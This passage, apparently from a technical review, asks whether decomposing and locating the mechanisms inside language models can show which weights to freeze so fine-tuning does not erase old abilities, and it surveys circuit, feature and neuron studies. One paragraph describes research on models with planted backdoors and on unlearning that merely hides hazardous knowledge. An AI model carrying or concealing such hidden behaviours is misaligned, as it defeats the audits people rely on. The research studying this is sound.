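In the attention layers, the subcomponents usually span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both have their largest weights in the head that does this most, but also have substantial weights in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others changed average attention very little. Freezing only the head with the largest weights would therefore have protected only part of the mechanism. Protecting the pair wouldn't be specific to any one ability, though, because each subcomponent matters on more than 96% of tokens.

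The second layer's query matrix has 768 inputs but only 15 active subcomponents, so projecting the read directions of all 15 out of every update would remove just 2% of the update's freedom. The value matrix has 226 active subcomponents, so the same protection would remove up to 29%. The other layers have two to four times as many active subcomponents as this one, so protecting all of theirs would remove more freedom. These numbers are still far more favourable than those for virtual weights, where the useful connections outnumbered the model's real weights.

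This protection sacrifices little, but it is incomplete. The text that activates these 15 subcomponents also puts a lot of other information into the residual stream. An update could make the weights read that information, which would change the queries on old text, just as the output for (3, 1) changed above.

A task can also depend on many more subcomponents than a quick search finds. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind the model's prediction of ">" after "< u , v", which has a probability of 0.547. When they removed everything else, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">". The same 14 failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of the rest to put back. A search that allowed for the adversary kept 162 subcomponents for a similar prediction two tokens earlier, after "u".

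Removing the second layer's attention outputs shows the same problem. In the original model, the removal cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In a larger set of subcomponents chosen with the adversary, the removal left the probability near 1 when the rest of the model was absent, but cut it to 0.021 when the adversary controlled the rest. So a small set can reproduce a behaviour by a route that the full model doesn't rely on. A developer who protected only that set would leave much of the real computation unprotected.

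### Changing one mechanism by hand

If subcomponents are real units, changing one should alter one behaviour without affecting others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but barely active on the same characters elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of the six with the direction for the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

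For comparison, they trained LoRA additions to do the same thing as the hand edit, with a penalty for changing the predictions on nearby tokens. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them. They also used the first editing technique they tried, so a better one might close the gap. Still, given enough data, training with a direct penalty on side effects did better than editing the mechanism they had located. In the experiment with Wikipedia facts, such a penalty also worked better than freezing.

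Another obstacle is the size of the helper network that predicts importance. It has eight layers of width 2,048, which alone have about 400 million weights, roughly 14 times as many as the matrices that VPD decomposed. It also isn't clear how to group subcomponents into whole mechanisms. The clustering method that Bushnaq and colleagues tried uses only which subcomponents matter on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens.

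### Reaching an 8-billion-weight model

VPD judges a split by the model's final output, so the training signal for an early matrix has to pass back through every later layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a signal closer to the matrix. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), dates from September 2026. It approximates a matrix's output $Wx$ by

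$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

and trains $\hat{y}$ to match $Wx$ directly. The switches $g_c$ are either 0 or 1, and they come from a sparse autoencoder that learns to describe the residual stream at the same time. Component $c$ is on exactly when feature $c$ is active, so each piece of the matrix has a corresponding feature. This also lets a researcher decompose one matrix in a large model without touching the others.

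Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model five texts, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to find the one that didn't belong. Guessing would score 0.2. They also removed the matrix components that most affected a chosen feature, and measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others. The table divides this result by the result of removing the same number of random components.

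| Model and matrix | Interpretability, ASPD | Interpretability, VPD | Edit precision, ASPD | Edit precision, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1× | 0.9× |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7× | 0.5× |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7× | 0.9× |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as a random assortment, and removing them was no more precise than removing random ones. This may be partly because VPD was designed to decompose a whole model at once, but here it decomposed only a single matrix. ASPD's edits were much more precise than random ones, but they still changed other features. On Qwen, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the others.

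Cao and colleagues also tested a transcoder, treating each of its features as a rank-one piece of the matrix. It did nearly as well as ASPD on several of these tests and better on some, scoring 0.60 for interpretability on Qwen and 4.3 times random for edits on Gemma. Much of ASPD's advantage over VPD may therefore come from sparse features and the local training signal, which transcoders also have.

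Unlike VPD, ASPD does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights or unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. This matters for protection because an ASPD component can be easy to understand and useful for editing without any guarantee about what happens when the rest of the matrix changes.

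The Qwen-3-8B result also covers only one attention matrix out of more than 200. The largest model that ASPD has decomposed throughout is GPT-2 small, where it split 72 matrices into 442,368 components. In that model, Cao and colleagues recovered parts of the known circuit for the indirect-object task, in which the model has to work out who receives something. The circuit relies on a head's attention to the repeated name, and removing one query component and one key component from the weights greatly weakened that attention.

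### Repairing a model by editing 0.016% of its weights

A language model can find useful weight edits without such a decomposition. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on an instruction-following test tripled.

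The edit made the small model repeat itself less, which doesn't show that mathematical ability sits in a tiny part of the model. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that the model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and wasn't simply bad at mathematics. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains that the model's residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when it loops, and that Astra edited two layers to push the other way. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

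The repair didn't depend on those particular weights either. Barry found that a linear program, a standard optimisation method, could make the same repair by changing an eighth as many weights. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations also worked, without changing any weights. The successful repairs all shift the activations in the same direction, and many different sets of weights can produce that shift.

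Critics mostly dispute how much the work shows about Astra. Goedecke argues that a skilled human researcher could have done all of the work. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that the programmer Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it conflates what a model can do by reading raw weights with what it can do by running code on them. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing full logs, but notes that some of their eight experiments rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. These criticisms don't undermine the repair itself, which made a large and measurable difference.

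Freezing nearly all of a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same if the few trainable weights can write to a direction that matters. The repair raised a maths score by 40 points while leaving 99.98% of the weights unchanged, and a harmful change of the same kind could presumably lower a score just as easily.

### Using components to constrain fine-tuning

None of these studies used parameter components to restrict later fine-tuning, so whether components help reduce forgetting is still an open question. For future work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a LoRA whose read or write directions come only from chosen subcomponents, and describing each training step by the subcomponents it strengthens or weakens. Cao and colleagues suggest decomposing the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version.

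Leaving the important subcomponents out of training wouldn't be enough. In the two-by-two example, even if a developer held the sum mechanism fixed and trained only the difference mechanism, training could turn the difference mechanism's read direction towards (1, 1), which would change the output on (1, 1). The developer has to restrict what the update reads, as the projection does.

There is also a looser restriction. For a subcomponent that reads along the unit vector $v$ and writes along the unit vector $u$, the update

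$$\Delta - u\,(u^\top \Delta v)\,v^\top$$

keeps the strength of that one connection but lets the model attach new outputs to the same input. This removes a single degree of freedom for each subcomponent, where the full projection removes one for every row of the matrix. It leaves more room to learn, at the risk that the new outputs interfere with the old ones in later layers.

The 67-million-weight model would suit a first test, because VPD has already decomposed all the matrices in its layers. A researcher could choose an old ability, such as closing brackets, and record which subcomponents it needs on a sample of text. The researcher would then fine-tune the model on something new, projecting those subcomponents' read directions out of every update. The test should measure retention on bracket problems outside that sample, and compare methods when they have learned the new task equally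 well.

Suppose this blocks $k$ input directions in a matrix. Fair alternatives would block the same number: $k$ random directions, the $k$ columns with the highest importance scores, or the $k$ directions that carry most of the old inputs' total squared size. The last option needs only a sample of activations and is a strong baseline, because no other choice of $k$ directions better protects the matrix's old outputs, on average, from a random update. Components could still do better if they identify which disturbances affect the model's final answer, which can't be determined from the size of the inputs. The comparison should also include a penalty on changed outputs, since that did well on facts and emoticons.

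The researcher should then repeat the procedure with a decomposition from a different random seed. If only one of the two decompositions protects brackets, a developer could not know in advance which one to trust.

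## Do circuits and features stay in place when a model is fine-tuned?

A developer has to choose which weights to protect before fine-tuning begins, so the choice is based on which parts matter in the original model. By the end of fine-tuning, an ability may depend on different parts. Some papers report that fine-tuning keeps the original mechanisms and others that it reorganises them, but they often measure different things, so their findings may not conflict.

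"Staying in place" can mean that the same components take part, that they do the same job, or that their weights haven't changed. Suppose one neuron doubles its input and a second triples the result. If fine-tuning swaps the two factors, the neurons together still multiply by six, but both weights have changed. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves both neurons' weights unchanged but alters an earlier layer, so that the first neuron receives information about a verb's tense instead of whether its subject is singular or plural. The neurons may still affect the output, but they no longer help with subject-verb agreement.

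Freezing weights guarantees only that those weights don't change. The developer needs the components to keep performing the same function, and a list of the components that take part in a computation is only indirect evidence that they do.

### The early case for stability

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each prompt puts objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". They compared the model with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user-shared conversations, while Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it.

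They searched the original model with path patching, which replaces what one head passes to another with activations from a scrambled prompt. Dropping heads that contributed less than 1% left a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. These heads form four groups that act in sequence. The first gathers information where the box's label first appears, the second picks it up at the label in the question, the third carries it to the last token, and the fourth uses it to attend to the right object.

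They ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models without searching for a new set. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and left the MLP layers intact.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
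| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. In Goat and FLoat, the circuit's 72 heads also did better than the full original Llama, so training had kept the old circuit in use and improved it.

To find out what the heads do, Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the name of a box or its place in the list. They swapped heads' activations between the two prompts and looked for heads where the swap changed the answer to match that difference. In all four models, the heads mainly passed along the position of the right box, and each group of heads had the same role as before fine-tuning.

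They then used cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. This method gives both models the same prompt, records the output of some heads in the fine-tuned model, and runs the original model with those outputs in place of its own. If accuracy rises, the patched outputs account for some of the improvement. Llama's accuracy rose with the fine-tuned circuit's activations, mainly because they carried more precise information about position, which helped the last group of heads attend to the right object. Since the original model's later layers could use the fine-tuned model's vectors, the two models must represent this information in compatible ways.

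The method doesn't show which weights produced the improvement, because a head's output depends on its own weights and on everything before it. The circuit survived about equally well in Goat, whose original matrices stayed fixed under LoRA, and in FLoat, whose matrices could all change. So keeping the original matrices fixed wasn't necessary for the circuit to survive.

Searching Goat and FLoat from scratch suggested that the circuit had changed more. Each search found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72, so the Jaccard overlap with the original circuit is at most 72/175, or 0.41, even though the original circuit recovers 88% of performance when tested in the new model. A mask over the original 72 heads would therefore cover most of the ability but miss about a hundred heads that the improved version also uses.

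A model can also keep an ability during pretraining while the components responsible for it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. The heads that continue a sequence, for example from "11" to "12", became weaker during training, but performance on the greater-than task didn't fall. On the indirect-object task, different heads came to carry out the same overall algorithm. Circuits in larger models were more stable, though some changed considerably even late in training. A mask made of particular heads would therefore have gone out of date even though a description of the algorithm stayed correct. Pretraining uses the same broad mix of text throughout, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may change circuits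 more than these results suggest.

### Tasks the model has yet to learn

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had found stability because they chose tasks the models could already do. GPT-2, for instance, gets about 98% of indirect-object prompts right before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead chose five kinds of arithmetic that the original models did badly on: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions.

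They trained Pythia-1.4B on each task with LoRA. They then used EAP-IG to find a circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges. To measure change, they counted how many nodes or edges entered or left the circuit between neighbouring checkpoints, averaged the counts and divided by the size of the original circuit. If the original circuit has 1,000 edges and 150 change at each step, the rate is 15%. On three of the tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The edges that changed were mostly in the middle layers, new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. There were fewer changes as training went on.

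The nodes mostly stayed in the circuit, but this is weaker support for freezing them than it seems. The measure makes nodes look stable because a node leaves the circuit only when it loses all of its edges. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges, so a circuit with 5% of the edges would have about 1,600 edges and an average of about 20 at each node. A node could exchange most of its connections, and perhaps change its function as a result, and still count as unchanged.

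The original circuits in these experiments are also odd things to preserve. Before fine-tuning, they reproduced 77.5% of the model's behaviour on addition and subtraction and over 80% on the other tasks. But the model got most of the answers wrong at that stage, so the circuits largely explain how it produced wrong answers. There is little reason to expect them to survive training that teaches the right ones.

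The two sets of results are consistent if fine-tuning mostly preserves a mechanism that already works and builds or rewires one where the model lacks it. The loss gives a reason to expect this, because when the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. The gradient is −0.95 at $p = 0.05$ and −0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the signal to change the circuit is about a hundredth as large on an example the model has mastered. The entity-tracking models hadn't trained on boxes at all, so their circuit may have been under even less pressure to change. It still gained about a hundred heads as the models improved, so fine-tuning didn't leave it entirely alone.

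Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used Mistral-7B to test the effect of mastery directly. They chose three tasks on which the model already scored above 70% and three on which it scored below 40%. They also made a version of the mastered tasks with only the questions the model already answered correctly. They measured how far a circuit had moved by estimating each edge's effect before and after training and summing the absolute changes. They checked how repeatable these estimates were by computing them from two random fifths of the data and correlating the rankings. The table shows their results averaged over the three tasks in each group, with distances in hundred-thousandths.

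| Tasks | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Repeatability, attention | Repeatability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Mastered, correct answers only | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Not mastered | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Attention circuits moved about 40% less for mastered tasks, as expected. But they moved just as far when the model had started with every answer right. A model can answer correctly while giving the answer a probability of only 0.6. The gradient is then still −0.4, so training continues to change the weights.

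Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits, which they link to skills, are volatile during fine-tuning, while MLP circuits, which they link to facts, are stable. Their table is weak evidence for this, because their distance measure sums over edges and attention has far more edges. A better comparison is between MLP distances on different tasks, which were 0.46 and 0.41 on two factual tasks and 0.84 and 0.74 on two pattern tasks (copying a repeated sequence and reversing a list). Circuits for facts may well be more stable, then. But a model can still lose a fact from a circuit that hasn't changed, if new facts with similar internal representations interfere with it.

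Training on other tasks at the same time made the circuit move more. The attention distance was 1.43 with the repeated-sequence task alone and 1.85 with ten other tasks mixed in, and the accuracy gain on the sequence task fell from 39 points to 23. The amount of data made little difference on the indirect-object task, where going from 500 training examples to 100,000 changed the attention distance only from 1.57 to 1.50. Much of the movement evidently happens with very little data, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on a small dataset will leave the circuit in place.

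### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

If RL forgets less than SFT, perhaps it also disturbs circuits less. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to answer science questions. To find a circuit, they made pairs of chemistry questions with different answers, for example by swapping the molecule. For each attention head, they then learned a value between 0 and 1 that controlled how much of the head's activation came from the altered question. They trained these values to favour the altered question's answer, with a penalty for using many heads, and the selected heads made up the circuit.

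In the original model, the circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's total. After SFT, a new search found 265 heads, including about 52% of the original 297. After RL, another search found 296 heads, including about 68% of the original heads.

These percentages need to be compared with chance, because the circuits are not very selective. The SFT circuit contains 46% of the model's heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. For RL, the figure is 51%. SFT kept about 18 more of the original heads than expected by chance, and RL kept about 49 more. RL's advantage is therefore larger than the raw percentages suggest, and the survival of half the circuit under SFT is only weak evidence that the circuit stays in place.

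The RL model started from the SFT model, which complicates the comparison. If SFT had already disrupted the circuit, RL would have had to bring heads back into it, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that this may happen. In runs that reached high scores on the new task, RL's overlap with the original circuit rose from 69.8% after the first epoch to 72.5% after the second, while SFT's fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. But they don't report repeating the circuit search on an unchanged model, so a rise of under three points could easily be noise.

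They also found that the RL model retained more on old tasks even though its outputs on those tasks had drifted further from the original model's. If this holds up, distance between outputs isn't always a good guide to forgetting, although Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift on the new task predicted forgetting well. Circuits might explain the retention instead, but these circuits are for chemistry questions, the new task, so keeping them doesn't directly explain why the model would keep following instructions or writing code. The evidence also comes from only one model, with 3 billion weights.

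They also compared each head's importance, meaning how much the original model relied on it, with how much its role in the circuit changed during fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.13 for SFT and 0.02 for RL, so neither method changed the most important heads much more or less than the others.

### Separating drift from noise

Comparing circuits before and after training takes two searches, and two searches can disagree even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose an edge's true effect stays the same but each measurement adds independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected absolute difference between two measurements is then

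$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat I_{\text{after}} - \hat I_{\text{before}}| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

Added up over thousands of edges, this gives a sizeable distance even without drift. In the Mistral-7B experiments, the tasks whose circuits moved furthest also had the least repeatable estimates. Some of the extra movement for unmastered tasks is probably measurement error, but it is hard to say how much without the distance between two estimates from the same untrained model.

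Aguilar's Fisher scores come close to providing the missing comparison, since fine-tuning changed which weights were selected more than a new sample of prompts did. The scores also concern abilities the model had before fine-tuning, which are the ones a developer cares about here. Most of the circuit studies instead follow the task the model is being trained on, where change is intended.

The entity-tracking result is the most convincing evidence of stability here because it came from running the original circuit in the fine-tuned model, which avoids comparing two noisy searches. The ability tested was also absent from the arithmetic training data. The result's main weakness as a guide to protection is that the 72 heads worked together with all of the fine-tuned model's MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether those layers could have changed in other ways without breaking the circuit.

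A better test would start with an ability that is absent from the fine-tuning data and search for its circuit twice in the original model, using a different sample of prompts each time. After fine-tuning, the researcher would repeat both searches, run the old circuits in the new model, and measure how much the weights in each component had changed. If circuits from the two models overlap about as much as circuits from the two samples in the same model, there is no evidence of drift. If the old circuits also work as well as before but their weights have changed a lot, freezing those weights might restrict learning for little benefit.

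### Do features survive?

Researchers can also take a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. If its features activate on the same text as before, the directions it found still seem to represent the same concepts.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a Gemma model before and after training on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. After 1,600 steps, the cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.996 in layer 7, 0.991 in layer 13 and 0.962 in layer 22. Despite this similarity, the features that the original model's SAE identified diverged significantly.

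Geometry can explain much of the gap. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.962, the part of one vector that is perpendicular to the other has $\sqrt{1 - 0.962^2}$, or 27%, of that vector's length. If the activation has length 100, the perpendicular part has length 27. If that part were spread at random over 2,500 dimensions, it would change the input to a typical feature by only about 0.5. If it were concentrated along one direction, it could change the input to a feature that reads along that direction by 27, enough to switch the feature on or off.

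Fine-tuning is likely to cause concentrated drift, because training on a narrow topic often shifts activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text. The Gemma study looks for such drift by finding the main directions of change. For each direction, it lists the features that align with it best and those that switch on or off most often.

A feature can stop activating after fine-tuning even though the model still represents the concept. Suppose the original model represents a concept with strength 10 along a direction $e$, and fine-tuning rotates that direction by 60 degrees. An SAE that still reads along $e$ gets $10\cos 60° = 5$, which might fall below the feature's threshold. If the directions that later layers read have rotated in the same way, the model's behaviour stays the same. Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model doesn't settle whether the concept is still there,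 because two SAEs can learn mostly different features even when trained on the same model.

Crosscoders avoid that problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. A crosscoder takes the two models' activations on the same token, $a_B$ for the base model and $a_F$ for the fine-tuned one, and computes a single list of feature activations $f$. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of write directions, $\hat a_B = D_B f$ and $\hat a_F = D_F f$. A common form minimises

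$$\tfrac12\lVert a_B - \hat a_B\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert a_F - \hat a_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^B\rVert + \lVert d_i^F\rVert\right),$$

where $d_i^B$ and $d_i^F$ are feature $i$'s write directions in the two models. If they have similar lengths and point the same way, the models share the feature. If they have similar lengths but different directions, fine-tuning has turned it. If $d_i^B$ is close to zero, the feature seems to be new.

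The penalty can make that last inference wrong. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $b$ to the base model's activation, and no other feature can account for it. The crosscoder's estimate $z$ of that contribution minimises $\frac12(b - z)^2 + \lambda z$, so $z = b - \lambda$, or zero if $b$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that contributes 0.8 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned one gets estimates of 0 and 4. Fine-tuning appears to have created the feature, when it only strengthened it. A developer who trusted this result would leave the feature out of any list of things to protect. A TopK crosscoder has no such penalty, so it avoids this particular mistake.

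Even a correct match doesn't establish that the same weights produce the feature. A feature can keep its direction while different neurons come to write it, just as the indirect-object algorithm persisted during pretraining while the heads implementing it changed. A stable feature is useful for projection, which protects directions, but a developer using a mask would still have to check whether the same neurons produce it.

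### Neurons and single weights

Neurons are easier to compare, because neuron 500 in a layer of the original model has an obvious counterpart in the fine-tuned one. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models that researchers had trained to have known flaws. Some had backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. Others misbehaved broadly after narrow training, or picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

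This supports the idea that neurons keep their functions, at least when the training is narrow. It also means that old and new behaviour may share neurons. The two needn't conflict, since training could change when earlier layers activate a neuron without changing the neuron's own weights. But the old ability could still suffer if the neuron starts adding its usual concept where it doesn't belong.

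Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the more general ones seemed to work through something like a backdoor. Ordinary forgetting may work differently, since these methods were designed to suppress particular knowledge. But a model can evidently fail a test while the parts behind the tested knowledge remain, and protecting those parts would not have prevented such a failure.

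The evidence on individual weights points more towards change. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that the weights that look important for a new task before supervised fine-tuning are very different from those that matter after it. (They call a single weight a "neuron".) They also used the original weights and a brief trial run of training to predict the tuned model's circuit. Their prediction was closer to the fully fine-tuned model's circuit than the original model's circuit was. They see a problem in having to search for the mechanism before training, when it only exists afterwards.

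Their derivation also shows how importance can move when weights don't. They score a part $a$ much as EAP scores an edge, multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by a gradient:

$$E(a) \approx \left(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}\right)\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

Both factors depend on weights throughout the model. If a small training step changes all the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the product rule gives

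$$\Delta E(a) \approx \left[\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\left(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}\right)\right]\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} + \left(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}\right)\left[\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right].$$

The first term captures changes in the part's own activity, perhaps because its input from an earlier layer has changed. The second captures changes in how later layers respond to the same activity. Suppose a neuron's activation differs by 2 between the prompts and the gradient is 0.5, so its effect is 1. If training changes only later layers and cuts the gradient to 0.1, the effect falls to 0.2, so the neuron loses most of its importance even though its weights and inputs haven't changed.

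Chen, Zhu and Wang use this expansion to predict which weights will matter after training. They rank weights for the task being learned, for which a working mechanism may not exist yet, so the turnover they report could be much higher than for an old ability. But the formula holds for old abilities too. Freezing a neuron fixes its own contribution to $\Delta\theta$ at zero, but every other layer can still change both terms.

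## Does freezing important weights preserve what they do?

Suppose a neuron has two frozen weights, 1 and 2, and receives the inputs (1, 1) on some old text. Its weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier layer, and the same text now produces the inputs (1, 0.4). The sum falls to 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Neither weight has changed, but later layers now receive 1.8 instead of 3.

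In general, if the inputs to a neuron with frozen weights $w$ shift by $\Delta x$, its weighted sum shifts by $w \cdot \Delta x$. The loss on the new data does not keep that shift small on old text. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "readout misalignment", where a feature no longer matches the part of the network that reads it. The paper also found that depth makes forgetting worse. That fits the example, because a frozen neuron with changed inputs passes a changed output to the frozen neurons after it.

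A network can lose its old ability entirely even when all its convolutions are frozen. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, trained image networks to recognise 20 kinds of object and then retrained them to read house numbers. When they froze every convolution and trained only a new output layer and the scale and shift of the normalisation layers, the networks learned the digits to 81.9% accuracy, but their accuracy on the old objects fell to 5.4%, about what guessing would give. When they also froze the normalisation layers, accuracy on the old objects was 63.1%.

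### Cutting the connections into a frozen core

One remedy is to remove every connection that runs from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, did this in small image networks. They trained each network with a penalty that left many neurons almost inactive, froze the active neurons as a core, and kept the rest trainable but set their connections into the core to zero. The core's first layer then depends only on the image and fixed weights, its second layer only on the first layer's core and fixed weights, and so on up to the output. Further training can't change the old task's outputs, provided that task has its own output layer or doesn't use the new neurons. Connections from the core to trainable neurons stay, so the new task can still use old features.

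Silencing neurons causes all the damage to the old task. Golkar and colleagues kept the damage small by choosing how many neurons to silence, usually accepting a loss of between 0.05% and 2%. A network trained without their penalty has no obvious set of idle neurons, so someone has to choose which neurons to protect.

Mobahi and Bartlett choose it by capacity, which measures how much a neuron contributes to the next layer. In the form that Aguilar uses, the capacity of neuron $i$ is

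$$c_i = \lVert w_i^{\text{out}} \rVert \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]},$$

the length of its vector of output weights times the typical size of its activation $a_i$. HOPE, Mobahi and Bartlett's compression method, removes neurons one by one. If $N$ neurons remain in a layer and their capacities add up to $E$, removing neuron $i$ costs $N c_i/(E - c_i)$. Their fine-tuning method, DEFT, freezes the neurons that were most costly to remove and cuts the connections into them. It also merges neurons that do nearly the same thing, to free some for the new task. In the house-number experiment, DEFT kept 52.1% accuracy on the old objects and reached 89.8% on the digits. EWC kept 6.7% and reached 93.9%.

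DEFT's score depends on the order of removal. Take a layer of four neurons with capacities 5, 3, 1 and 1. Removing one of the small neurons costs 4 × 1/9, or 0.44. Removing its twin next costs 3 × 1/8, or 0.38, although the two are equally important. Aguilar's removal-value approximates the average over all orders by computing every cost in the intact layer:

$$\Phi_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}.$$

The four neurons then score 4, 1.71, 0.44 and 0.44. Within a layer, these scores give the same ranking as capacity, so the formula matters only for comparing neurons in different layers.

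Aguilar tested both scores on the same pair of tasks with VGG-8, a small convolutional network, running 20 transfers with different classes and random seeds. Each core was trained twice, once with the incoming connections cut and once with them kept. Accuracy on the digits was between 80% and 82% every time, so the table shows only the old task.

| Frozen core | Share of neurons frozen | Connections cut | Connections kept |
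|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| DEFT | 40% | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| Removal-value | 40% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| Random | 70% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| DEFT | 70% | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| Removal-value | 70% | 57.3% | 5.6% |

When the connections were kept, every core ended within about two points of guessing, however well it was chosen. The random core's small lead in that column means little, since none of the networks could still do the task. When the connections were cut, the choice of core made a difference of almost 50 points.

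Removal-value's lead over DEFT is less certain. Aguilar compared the methods on an easier transfer between two sets of CIFAR-100 classes. At equal accuracy on the new task, removal-value did far better than a random core, but its lead over DEFT was too small to distinguish from noise.

The high learning rate also makes the "kept" column look worse than it would in ordinary practice. Aguilar trained the cores at 20 times the rate used for a comparison run with nothing frozen. The slower run reached the same accuracy on digits and kept 32.6% on the old task, more than either chosen core kept at 40%. Isolating a core beat training more slowly only when the core held most of the network. Freezing 70% of the neurons in two adjacent layers fixes 49% of the connections between them, removes 21% and leaves 30% to train.

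A core that has lost its incoming connections must do the old task without the rest of the network. Researchers use nearly the same test to measure a circuit's faithfulness. So if a language model could be cut up like VGG-8, a faithful circuit would be a good candidate for protection, and it wouldn't matter much that other circuits fit equally well.

### Why transformers have no clean cut

A neuron in a transformer's MLP layer reads the residual stream. In layer $\ell$, at token $t$, the weighted sum for a neuron with weights $w$ is

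$$s_t\,\langle w \odot g,\; h_t \rangle, \qquad h_t = e_t + \sum_{k<\ell}\big(A_k(t) + M_k(t)\big) + A_\ell(t).$$

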